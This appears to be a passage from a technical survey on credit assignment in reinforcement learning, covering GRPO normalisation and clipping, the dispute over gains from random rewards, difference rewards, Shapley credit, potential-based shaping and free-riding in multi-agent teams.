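The original reward had only two levels. The division splits each of them by length.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and named the result Dr. GRPO. In training runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GRPO's answers kept getting longer even after reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter. Many people had taken such growth as a sign that models were learning to reason at greater length, but some of this apparent progress may have come from an averaging step. That step also appeared in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, although the published PPO formula does not contain it.

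The effect on accuracy can be small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) varied these choices one at a time in a model with about a billion parameters. After 80 steps, standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy, and Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. Dr. GRPO's average lead of about 1 point was smaller than the 1.5-point gap between its own runs. However, the training was short, and accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has learned to prefer longer or shorter answers. Related biases have led agent teams to take fewer turns, and have led a model trained with a baseline computed at each step to give one-step answers.

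### What clipping does

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so PPO and GRPO usually take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the answers. The algorithm tracks this with the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and *clipping* limits how far changing that ratio can improve the objective. With the common setting of 0.2, raising the probability of a token with positive credit no longer improves the objective once its ratio passes 1.2, and lowering the probability of a token with negative credit no longer improves it once the ratio falls below 0.8.

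Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, worked out what this does when the rewards are random. A coin flip decides each answer's reward, so positive and negative credit are equally likely to fall on any token and the unclipped updates average to zero. Clipping blocks one of the two directions outside the permitted range:

| Ratio of new to old probability | Positive credit | Negative credit | Average push |
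|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Up | Blocked | Up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Up | Down | None |
| Above 1.2 | Blocked | Down | Down |

On average, clipping pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities. Shao and colleagues conjecture that this favours tokens that were already likely. If the upper limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token with probability 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never pushes it down. A token with probability 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, so small random movements can trigger the downward push. Over many updates, the policy may concentrate on what it already tended to write.

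### Training on random rewards

Shao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps under five different rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the model's accuracy was 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
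| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues identified one candidate, the model's habit of writing Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. Forcing each answer to open with a sentence proposing Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

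Code is only part of the explanation. When answers containing Python earned no reward, rewarding boxed answers stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500.

The gains from random rewards mostly did not appear in other model families. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Amplifying a habit raises the score only if the habit works. Some of these models never wrote code, so training had no coding habit to amplify. One OLMo model used code in 98% of its answers but was right only 21% of the time with it, against 40% without.

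This is one of the clearest demonstrations that an update rule can change behaviour even when the reward contributes nothing to the change. The behaviour that changed was a way of solving problems rather than an acquired goal, since every version of the model was answering the same questions.

### The dispute over the explanation

Shao and colleagues also trained without clipping. In two set-ups, the algorithm took only one step per batch, so the old and new policies were the same and clipping never applied. Accuracy stayed within a narrow range, but these runs also made only an eighth as many updates. When they instead deleted the clipping term, the runs were erratic, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

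Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached the opposite conclusion using the same model and settings. Their unclipped runs often improved, and their clipped runs sometimes declined. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation doesn't rule out the clipping explanation, because it compares absolute sizes. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, whereas a small correction in a consistent direction can accumulate over hundreds of steps. Their training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than this calculation is.

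They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers in a group are correct, random rewards cost the correct answers an expected

$$\frac{n_c\,(G-n_c)}{G}$$

in total credit compared with accurate rewards. For 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But accurate rewards would have given the correct answers exactly that amount, so in both cases their expected credit under random rewards is zero. The formula may explain why strong models train more steadily. It does not identify what pushes their accuracy up.

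Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math family. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before its gradients exploded, and it also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no comparable gain.

Memorisation is another possible cause. The text of MATH-500 was public before Qwen2.5 was trained, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each problem and could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the comparison of correct, random and wrong rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement beyond the original model's abilities. Shao and colleagues' results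 are consistent with this. On a 2025 contest written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct-answer reward changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The low starting score also exaggerates the gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, underestimated their models' scores before training. Liu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on the same benchmark when given the bare question without the usual instructions. Random rewards took it to about 71%. The Spurious Rewards team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt alone added 19.4 points. A change of prompt could therefore produce most of the gain from random rewards, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training taught the model new mathematics. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and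 colleagues write that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

Comparisons between algorithms still suggest that the update rule matters. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that performance under random rewards stayed flat with RLOO but could rise or fall considerably with PPO and GRPO. They then tried a simple bandit, where memorised benchmarks and Python cannot affect the result. GRPO drifted towards the choices the starting policy already preferred, but REINFORCE did not.

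The starting model also affects the results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two checkpoints from slightly different points in the original training of one OLMo 2 model, trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards, and got different results. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the original gain as unresolved, since the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Clipping, memorisation and a low starting score could each account for part of the gain.

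### Selection or a changed objective

One way to sort these effects is to imagine larger and larger samples and smaller and smaller steps, until each update matches its average. Premature commitment then disappears, because it depends on a run of unlucky samples. A baseline can determine which policy a finite training run settles on, but the learner could already have reached that policy, and it still earns less reward than the best one.

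Clipping has no effect if the algorithm takes a single step per batch. With several steps, it changes the average update but doesn't consistently favour any kind of answer. It restrains movement away from the policy that generated the latest batch, so its effect depends on what that policy already does, as when it amplifies Qwen's habit of using Python. This can matter a great deal when the reward does not distinguish between two behaviours, because the update rule and the starting model then determine which one is reinforced.

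GRPO divides by the standard deviation and by length, and both divisions change the objective in ways that a larger sample does not remove. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much accuracy on one question counts relative to accuracy on another. Dividing by length adds a preference that the designer did not put in the reward. In groups with both right and wrong answers, it favours shorter answers among the right ones and longer answers among the wrong ones.

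## Difference rewards and the incentives they create

A *difference reward* is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have had with one agent absent or taking a default action. Write $G$ for the team's reward, $z$ for what all the agents do, $z_{-i}$ for what everyone except agent $i$ does, and $c_i$ for the default action. Then

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}, c_i).$$

If a team delivers ten parcels and would have delivered eight without one of its robots, that robot's difference reward is 2.

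For a single decision, the subtracted term works like a baseline and does not change the objective. But agents that act many times usually add up their difference rewards over the episode, and the sum can favour a plan that is worse for the team.

### Origins in the design of collectives

Difference rewards come from NASA research on large systems with little central control, such as groups of satellites or the routers in a network. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, assumed that each component runs its own reinforcement learning algorithm and that the designer has a score for the whole system. They asked which private reward each component should pursue so that the system scores well. They wanted to avoid failures such as the tragedy of the commons, in which each user gains by taking more of a shared resource and everyone ends up worse off. The designer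 of artificial agents can choose their rewards freely, whereas regulators facing this problem have to work with people's existing preferences.

When every agent receives the team's reward, the noise from teammates that COMA was designed to reduce gets worse as the number of agents grows. Bagnell and Ng proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that, in the worst case, algorithms that learn only from a team reward need a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of agents.

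### Factoredness and learnability

A good private reward needs two properties. It is *factored* if whatever helps the agent also helps the team. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, define this for a private reward $g_i$ as

$$g_i(z) \ge g_i(z') \iff G(z) \ge G(z')$$

for every pair $z$ and $z'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s part. The team reward is factored by definition. The difference reward is factored because nothing agent $i$ does affects the subtracted term, so $D_i$ and $G$ rise or fall by the same amount when only agent $i$ changes.

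*Learnability* measures how far the reward reflects the agent's own action rather than everyone else's. In the version that Kim, Chowdhary and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use, it is a ratio of signal to noise:

$$\lambda_i(z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z_i'}\,\big|g_i(z) - g_i(z_{-i}, z_i')\big|}{\mathbb{E}_{z_{-i}'}\,\big|g_i(z) - g_i(z_{-i}', z_i)\big|}.$$

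The numerator is how much the reward changes when the agent acts differently, and the denominator is how much it changes when the other agents do.

*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) includes a congestion problem that shows how one of the two properties can hold without the other. A hundred agents choose among five sections of a beach, and a section with $x$ agents scores $x e^{-x/7}$, which is highest at seven agents. The team's reward is the sum of the section scores. With so many agents, the best arrangement puts seven on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a total of 10.3.

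Consider one of the 72. It can stay, or it can move to a section that already has seven agents. The selfish reward is the score of the agent's own section. To estimate the noise, suppose the agent stays while seven others leave one of the good sections for the crowded one:

| Reward | Agent stays | Agent moves | Agent stays, seven others move | Signal divided by noise | Favours the team's better option? |
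|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.002 | 2.551 | 0.001 | about 1,700 | No |
| Team | 10.303 | 10.280 | 7.726 | 0.009 | Yes |
| Difference | −0.0003 | −0.0239 | −0.0001 | about 120 | Yes |

The selfish reward is easy to learn from but favours the wrong choice. The team reward favours the right choice but is hard to learn from, because the other agents' moves change it a hundred times as much as the agent's own move does. The difference reward is both factored, meaning that it favours the right choice, and learnable, meaning that it is easy to learn from.

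Selfish agents can also get stuck in an even split, with 20 on each section. The team then scores only 5.7, but no agent gains by moving to a section that would then hold 21. Under the difference reward, the first agent to move raises both its own reward (from −0.110 to −0.103) and the team's score.

Factoredness only concerns changes by one agent at a time. In a single decision, the difference reward has the same *Nash equilibria* as the team reward. These are joint choices where no agent benefits by changing only its own action. They include bad equilibria, such as two robots both waiting instead of lifting a box together.

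### Beach and gridworld experiments

Devlin and colleagues trained agents on the beach problem with Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. They did 30 runs of 20,000 episodes with each reward. Agents with selfish rewards did poorly, those with the team reward did significantly better, and those with difference rewards did significantly better still.

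In the other task, four agents started near the centre of a grid and tried to observe four points near the corners. One point was worth 5 and the others 1, and only the best observation of each point counted for the team. On a 10-by-10 grid, selfish rewards did as well as difference rewards. On a 100-by-100 grid, selfish rewards did significantly better, even though they are not factored (two agents observing the same point both collect its full value).

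Devlin and colleagues explain the small-grid result by noting that agents rarely work at cross-purposes in this task, so using the selfish reward for its clearer signal does little harm to the team's performance. The difference reward is also zero at a point that a teammate observes better, so on a large grid it may give an agent little guidance. Because the difference reward is factored, an agent's improvements also help the team, but the agent still has to find them.

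### Choosing the default

In a single decision, the default acts as a baseline, so changing it does not affect how the agent's actions rank. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* notes that the default can be any fixed value or an average over the agent's possible actions.

Weighting the average by the agent's own action probabilities gives the *aristocrat utility*, the direct ancestor of COMA's baseline. The version that removes the agent is called the *wonderful life utility*, after the film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, the aristocrat utility is more learnable than the wonderful life utility but harder to compute, and both are usually more learnable than the team reward.

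The default can also be more drastic than standing still. Agogino and Tumer treat each state that a single agent visits as a separate decision-maker, and their default is a null action that ends all later reward. If a path earns 3 and then 4, replacing the second decision with the null action reduces the total from 7 to 3. The difference reward for that decision is therefore 4, the same as its return. In this sense, ordinary returns are difference rewards whose default is to end all later reward.

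When a task needs several agents, the difference reward can be zero even for an agent that is in the right place. For example, if a site needs three rovers before the team earns anything, removing a rover that waits there alone doesn't change the team's score, so the rover gets no credit. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) describes D++, a remedy from earlier work that adds imagined copies of the agent and measures how the team's score changes. With two copies beside it, the waiting rover would earn credit. But this credit depends on teammates who aren't there, so it may keep a rover waiting when it could be doing useful work alone.

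When an agent sees only part of the situation, its difference reward can be computed from that part alone. Agogino and Tumer point out that this reward is easier to learn from but no longer factored, which means the agent can raise it while lowering the team's actual reward.

### Sharing the reward with Shapley values

Difference rewards do not generally add up to the team's reward. If two robots are both needed to lift a box worth 10, each has a difference reward of 10. If either could lift it alone and both do, each has a difference reward of 0, although the team earns 10.

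The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, divides the reward so that the shares do add up. Imagine the $n$ agents joining the team one at a time in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which the reward rises when it joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the whole team, $S$ is a group (or *coalition*) of agents who have already joined, and $v(S)$ is the reward that group would earn. In both box examples, each robot's share is 5. The difference reward uses only the comparison in which everyone else is already present, so it needs one extra evaluation per agent. An exact Shapley calculation needs the reward of every coalition, which is 1,024 evaluations for ten agents.

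Recent proposals use Shapley values to train teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines Shapley-based credit with a reward shared by all agents and a reward for tool use. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) uses Shapley values to distribute credit when the team succeeds, and argues that an agent earns almost nothing by duplicating another's work.

That argument holds for coalitions that already include the other agent, but the Shapley value also averages over coalitions that don't. Suppose agent A does a job worth 10, and agent B can either repeat it or do a different job worth 4:

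| B's choice | Team reward | B's difference reward | B's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat A's job | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Do the other job | 14 | 4 | 4 |

If B maximises its Shapley value, it repeats A's job and lowers the team's reward by 4. The Shapley value divides each outcome's reward fairly, but it is not factored, so it can give the wrong incentive to an agent choosing between outcomes.

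Some learned methods also require the agents' rewards to add up to the team's, to keep the best policy unchanged. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this guarantee fragile because it fails whenever the network that predicts the shares makes an error. The example with agents A and B shows that even shares with the right total can give the wrong incentive to an agent that maximises only its own share.

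### Preventing a fire or putting it out

Suppose an agent makes two decisions, the first of which is whether to prevent a fire or let it start. This first decision earns no reward. If there is no fire, the team then earns 10 whatever the agent does. If there is a fire, the team earns 8 if the agent puts it out and 0 if it does nothing. Preventing the fire is therefore the better plan, because the team earns 10 instead of at most 8.

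If the agent is trained to maximize the sum of difference rewards given at each step, with "do nothing" as the default, it learns to let fires start. After it prevents a fire, the team earns 10, but the team would also have earned 10 if the agent had done nothing at that point, so the agent's credit is 0. After a fire has started, putting it out earns the team 8 and doing nothing earns 0, so the credit is 8.

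| Rule for credit | Prevent the fire | Let it start, then put it out |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 10 | 8 |
| Step by step, default does nothing | 0 | 8 |
| Step by step, default puts out any fire | 0 | 0 |
| Compared with the agent's absence from the start | 10 | 8 |

More data will not correct this, because the difference rewards add up to a different objective from the team's. Each step's comparison is accurate, but it takes the current state as given, and the agent's earlier action helped produce that state. Once the agent has prevented a problem, it must outperform a default that benefits from that prevention to earn a positive reward. Over several steps, the choice of default also affects how plans rank, which it could not do in a single decision.

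If the agent is absent from the start, the fire breaks out and nobody puts it out, so the team earns 0. Subtracting 0 from each plan's reward preserves their order. The original theory calls for this comparison because Agogino and Tumer define agent $i$'s part of $z$ as everything its actions influence, which here includes whether there is a fire. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* states the general result that if the counterfactual fixes everything the agent can affect, a difference reward is factored however the system behaves over time.

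Adding up one-step comparisons is safe when removing the agent also removes all effects of its earlier actions. Devlin and colleagues' tasks nearly meet this condition. Their agents see only their own positions and don't alter the beach or the points of interest, so one agent's earlier moves don't change what the others do later in the episode. In other tasks, an agent's effects can remain after it is removed, such as changes to a fire, tools left in useful places or half-finished documents.

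### What the convergence proof assumes

Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, combined difference rewards with REINFORCE. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, computes the aristocrat utility at each step and credits each action with the discounted sum from that step on:

$$\Delta G_t^i = \sum_{l\ge 0}\gamma^l\Big[R(s_{t+l},\mathbf a_{t+l}) - \sum_b \pi^i(b\mid s_{t+l})\,R\big(s_{t+l},(\mathbf a_{t+l}^{-i}, b)\big)\Big].$$

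They state that this leaves the expected update unchanged and that the team therefore converges to a local optimum of its reward. Their proof treats the subtracted terms as a baseline and takes them outside the sum over the agent's action at time $t$. This is valid for the term at time $t$, but the later terms depend on later states, which the action may have influenced. Those terms can come outside the sum only if the action has no effect on those states.

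The same step is valid in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026), where the baseline, like COMA's, uses only the current state and the teammates' current actions.

In Dr.Reinforce, the later terms have a specific effect. In any later state, the agent's difference reward averages to zero over its own action, because the method subtracts exactly that average. So for every $l \ge 1$,

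$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi^i(a_t^i\mid s_t)\;\big(\text{difference reward at } t+l\big)\Big] = 0.$$

The later rewards add noise to the credit for the action at time $t$ but do not change its average. With exact rewards, the expected update credits an action only with its immediate effect, as if the discount factor were zero. In the fire example, preventing the fire and letting it start both have an average credit of 0, so the agent does not learn to prefer prevention. An ordinary policy gradient would favour prevention, which earns 10, while letting the fire start earns at most 8.

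Castellini and colleagues' experiments do not expose this problem. In one task, rovers on a 10-by-10 grid had to spread out to cover an equal number of landmarks. The reward depended on the distance from each landmark to the nearest rover, with a penalty for collisions. A step towards an uncovered landmark should improve this reward almost at once, so a short-sighted learner can do well. In the other task, a team of predators followed a randomly moving prey and earned a bonus whenever one of them was within one cell of it.

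Over ten runs per setting, Dr.Reinforce learned good policies on the rover task at every team size tested. A version that learns a model of the reward always beat COMA on this task, but did worse than the exact version in larger teams. On the predator task, the learned-model version came close to the exact one, while COMA did worse than independent REINFORCE learners when there were five or eight predators.

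Castellini and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over COMA to an easier learning problem. Their network only has to predict the immediate reward, which stays the same as the policies change, whereas COMA's critic has to predict a return that changes with them. Their measurements of prediction error support this. But the expected update of Dr.Reinforce uses only immediate rewards, so these tasks cannot show whether the method handles delayed consequences.

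### A test on simulated wildfires

Moghaddasi's benchmark, FLARE, is a harder test because the agents' actions change the fire they later face. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid for up to 100 steps. At each step, the simulator replays the fire's spread without one agent's suppression and credits that agent with the burning it prevented in that step. The learning algorithm adds up these credits over time.

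Both versions of the step use the same random events, so luck in the fire's spread cancels out. Two tests used an earlier version of the rules. In the first, drawing separate random events for the two versions made the variance of the credit 934 times as large. The second compared three defaults: deleting the suppression, making the same move without it, and staying in place without it. The immediate credit was identical in all 256 sampled cases, but staying in place left the agent in a different position in 243 of them, so the choice of default could still matter over several steps.

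Moghaddasi trained eight policies with each reward and tested them on 30 new fires. The burn score averages how long each cell burned, up to a cap, so lower is better:

| Reward | Burn score, main rules | Burn score, crews carry water and firelines may start from burned ground |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local reward for suppression at the fire's edge | 24.7% | 17.5% |
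| Difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |

Difference rewards won all eight paired comparisons with each of the other rewards, under both sets of rules. Policies trained with credit from a COMA-style critic scored 27.0% under the main rules, no better than with the shared reward, although half of these policies had stopped learning.

In principle, the crews had an incentive to keep the fire going, since they could earn no more credit once it was out. Nothing in the results suggests that this incentive outweighed the benefit of a clearer signal. On one fire that Moghaddasi chose in advance, crews trained with difference rewards had put it out by step 69, with a burn score of 4.0%. With crews trained on the shared reward, the fire was still spreading at step 100, and the score was about 18%. But every episode began with a fire already burning, so the crews never had the chance to prevent one.

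The one-step comparison also undervalues preparation. A fireline, a strip of bare soil, may stop the fire many steps after a crew has cleared it, but by then both versions of the replay include the strip, so the crew earns nothing for it. On the same fire, the ground crews favoured putting water directly on the flames. The one-step credit may have encouraged this, although water was also free for them under the main rules. Moghaddasi suggests computing the credit over several steps, which would reward a crew for the spread its fireline later blocks.

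### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to speed up learning, known as *reward shaping*, can easily teach the wrong behaviour. Devlin and colleagues recall an experiment in which an agent was supposed to learn to ride a bicycle to a destination, but learned to ride in circles because it earned a bonus for each step it stayed balanced.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell introduced a form of shaping that prevents this. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and each move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

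$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over an episode, each potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels when it leaves:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the shaping rewards contribute only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return. The agent cannot affect its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every plan from that state by the same amount. The best plan therefore stays the best, and the agent earns nothing extra by riding in a circle.

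With several agents, potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. Devlin and colleagues note that difference rewards lack this guarantee. An earlier proof showed that only potential-based shaping is safe in every task, so they conclude that difference rewards must change the equilibria in some task. The fire example is one such task, because letting the fire start is never the best plan under the team reward but becomes the best plan under step-by-step difference rewards.

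They also found a way to use the same counterfactual safely. Their method, Counterfactual as Potential (CaP), keeps the team reward and sets each state's potential to the team's score there without the agent. In the fire example, that is 10 if there is no fire and 0 if there is one. With a potential of 0 at the start and no discounting, the rewards become:

| Plan and rule | First step | Second step | Total |
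|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent, difference reward | 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 |
| Prevent, CaP | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | 10 |
| Let it start and put it out, difference reward | 0 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 |
| Let it start and put it out, CaP | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 8 + 0 − 0 = 8 | 8 |

Both rules subtract 10 in the second step after prevention, but only CaP has already given the agent that 10 for reaching a state in which the team does well without its help.

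In Devlin and colleagues' experiments, CaP significantly outperformed the team reward alone on both the beach and the grid, although difference rewards did better than CaP on the beach. The most successful method combined difference rewards with a hand-designed potential. This combination converged 23.8 times as fast as difference rewards alone on the one-step beach problem, and reached a team score 196% higher on the large grid. Its guarantee is weaker than CaP's because the potential preserves the equilibria of the difference rewards rather than those of the team reward.

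The guarantee also depends on how the algorithm uses the potential. *PGPO* (2026), a method for training language-model agents over several turns, estimates potentials from groups of sampled episodes and turns the differences between those potentials into an advantage signal. The classical result assumes fixed potentials added to the reward, so it does not automatically apply here.

Even valid shaping can change which equilibrium a team reaches. When Devlin and colleagues used a potential that drew agents towards slightly overcrowded sections of the beach, the team's final performance got worse, although the set of equilibria had not changed.

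## Free-riding in teams and which of its causes counterfactual credit removes

Free-riding happens when an agent contributes little but is still rewarded for the team's success. Researchers call such an agent *lazy*. Papers often recommend counterfactual credit as a remedy, but how well it works depends on the cause, and there are at least three. First, an agent may bear the full burden of its effort but get only part of the benefit. Second, its credit may be so noisy that it cannot learn whether working is better than idling. Third, one agent may learn faster than another, after which the slower one helps the team most by staying out of the way. Counterfactual credit helps most with noise and does little about the third cause. It also removes the first, but so does giving every agent the whole team reward.

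### Private cost and shared benefit

Suppose two workers can each make an effort that costs them 0.3 and adds 0.5 to their joint output. The effort is worth making because it produces more than it costs. But if they split the output equally, a worker who makes the effort gets back only 0.25 and ends up 0.05 worse off, so both shirk.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this problem for firms. Splitting the output differently does not help if the workers' pay depends only on total output and always adds up to it. When both workers make the effort, output is 1, and when one stops, it falls to 0.5. To keep either worker from stopping, each worker's pay must fall by at least 0.3 when output falls. The two cuts would total at least 0.6, but total pay falls by only 0.5.

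Border's *Moral hazard in teams* proves the general result with the same kind of sum. Suppose any one of $n$ workers could ease off and lower output by a small amount $\varepsilon$. To deter each worker, the resulting cut in their pay must be at least as large as the effort they would save. The $n$ pay cuts add up to $\varepsilon$, because pay always adds up to output. But at the efficient level of effort each worker would save almost $\varepsilon$, so the savings add up to nearly $n\varepsilon$, and the pay cuts are too small to deter everyone.

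Holmstrom's solution is to add a principal, someone outside the team who does not have to pay out everything the team produces. For example, the principal could pay each worker 0.5 if output reaches 1 and nothing otherwise. A worker who stopped working would then save 0.3 but lose 0.5.

A designer of artificial agents has an easier job, because rewards are only numbers and every agent can receive the whole team reward at once:

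| Reward for each agent | Gain from working, after the cost of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Half the output | 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05 |
| The whole output | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 |
| Difference reward, compared with idling | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 |

The difference reward removes the incentive to shirk, but it gives exactly the same incentive as the undivided team reward.

How credit is divided matters more when agents keep separate rewards. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) includes a cooking task in which one agent supplies what the other places. When both agents got credit for a placement, they learned to cooperate. When only the placing agent got credit, the return fell by 65 points, to 0.4. A counterfactual comparison should credit the supplier too, since without the supplier there would be nothing to place. But the paper notes that the division makes no difference to a learner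 with a single team reward.

Language-model agents in training often have no private cost at all. *s³* (2026), a method for training teams of them, does charge for tokens, but it charges the whole team and only when the team succeeds. The reward is

$$R = S\,(1 - 0.25\,u),$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. Suppose three of four agents use their full allowance and succeed 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.65. If the fourth does the same, a success pays only 0.75, so its work is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate above 87%. Otherwise everyone does better if it stays silent. An idle agent may simply be doing what is best for the team.

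Language models can also free-ride without any training on the task. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) had models play a game in which players pay into a common pool that has to reach a target. Most models paid less when more of the other players were copies of Grok 4.20, a generous contributor. Playing with five copies of Grok, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped paying once the pool reached the target, while GPT-5.6 Luna paid less from the start. Qwen3-235B did not reduce its payments. This is free-riding in the economists' sense, but the experiment doesn't show which training method produced the behavior.

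### Credit too noisy to learn from

An agent can also become lazy even when its reward includes no penalty for effort. Suppose a team succeeds 90% of the time when one agent works and 80% when that agent idles. If every success earns a reward of 1, training reinforces idling after four out of five idle episodes and working after nine out of ten working episodes. The average update still favours work, but the difference is small and takes many episodes to show.

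Suppose the agent currently works half the time. Under each rule below, the log-odds of working rise by an average of 0.025 per episode, for a step of size 1. The last column gives the number of episodes after which this average is as large as its standard error, a rough measure of how long the right direction takes to emerge:

| Amount subtracted from the team's reward | Standard deviation of one update | Episodes |
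|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 339 |
| The average reward, 0.85 | 0.18 | 50 |
| The reward from a separate run in which the agent idles | 0.27 | 115 |
| The reward from the same run, with the same luck, if the agent had idled | 0.11 | 19 |

The last row assumes that the agent's work never turns a success into a failure. The comparison is then very effective, because most of the team's luck cancels. Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator makes this kind of comparison when it replays a step with the same random events. Comparing against a separate run does worse here than subtracting a plain average, because the separate run has different random events, which add noise.

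When agents interact, an agent's contribution also depends on which other agents are on the team, as *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out. The agent in the example adds 10 percentage points to this team's success rate but might add 50 to a weaker team's.

The problem is worse when agents see only part of the situation. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call a reward spurious if it comes from teammates' behaviour that the agent did not observe. They cite an earlier result in which two independent learners, with only three actions each, failed at a game because neither could tell its partner's exploration from chance.

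### One agent learns first

The term "lazy agent" comes from the same paper. Sunehag and colleagues first trained a single central learner to control two agents, and it learned policies in which one agent was active and the other did almost nothing. Once the first agent had learned something useful, the second agent's exploration interfered with the first agent's behavior and lowered the team's reward, so the second agent stopped exploring.

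In their football example, two players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better scorer. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots than when that player leaves the shot to its partner, so the weaker player learns not to shoot.

With accurate counterfactual credit, the weaker player would still learn to pass instead of shooting. If the better player scores with 30% of shots and the weaker with 10%, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average when the weaker player shoots instead of passing, so the shot should get negative credit. With practice the weaker player might reach 40%, but comparing a shot with a pass under the current policies does not measure the value of practice. The credit is correct, but the team still ends up with an inferior arrangement, as in the example of two robots that learn to wait instead of lifting a box together.

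An agent that is already lazy may rarely give a counterfactual method different messages to compare. Suppose it writes something useful only 1% of the time and otherwise sends a blank message. If the algorithm samples two alternative messages, at least one is useful in only about 2% of comparisons. In the rest, both are blank, so neither does better on average, and these comparisons don't systematically train the agent to work.

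Sunehag and colleagues' own remedy does not use a counterfactual. They approximate the value of the team's joint action as a sum,

$$Q_{\text{team}} \approx q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n,$$

in which $q_i$ depends only on what agent $i$ has seen and done. The algorithm trains the sum on the team's reward, and each agent then chooses the action with the highest value in its own term. This encourages each term to capture the part of the reward that its agent's own observations can explain. In a range of two-player maze tasks, agents trained this way did much better than central or independent learners.

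The experimenters also let the agents share network weights, so that each could use what the other learned. With fully shared weights, two agents with the same history behave the same way, and neither can fall behind. Some tasks need agents to specialise, so for these the experimenters told each agent its role, which let the agents' behaviour diverge again.

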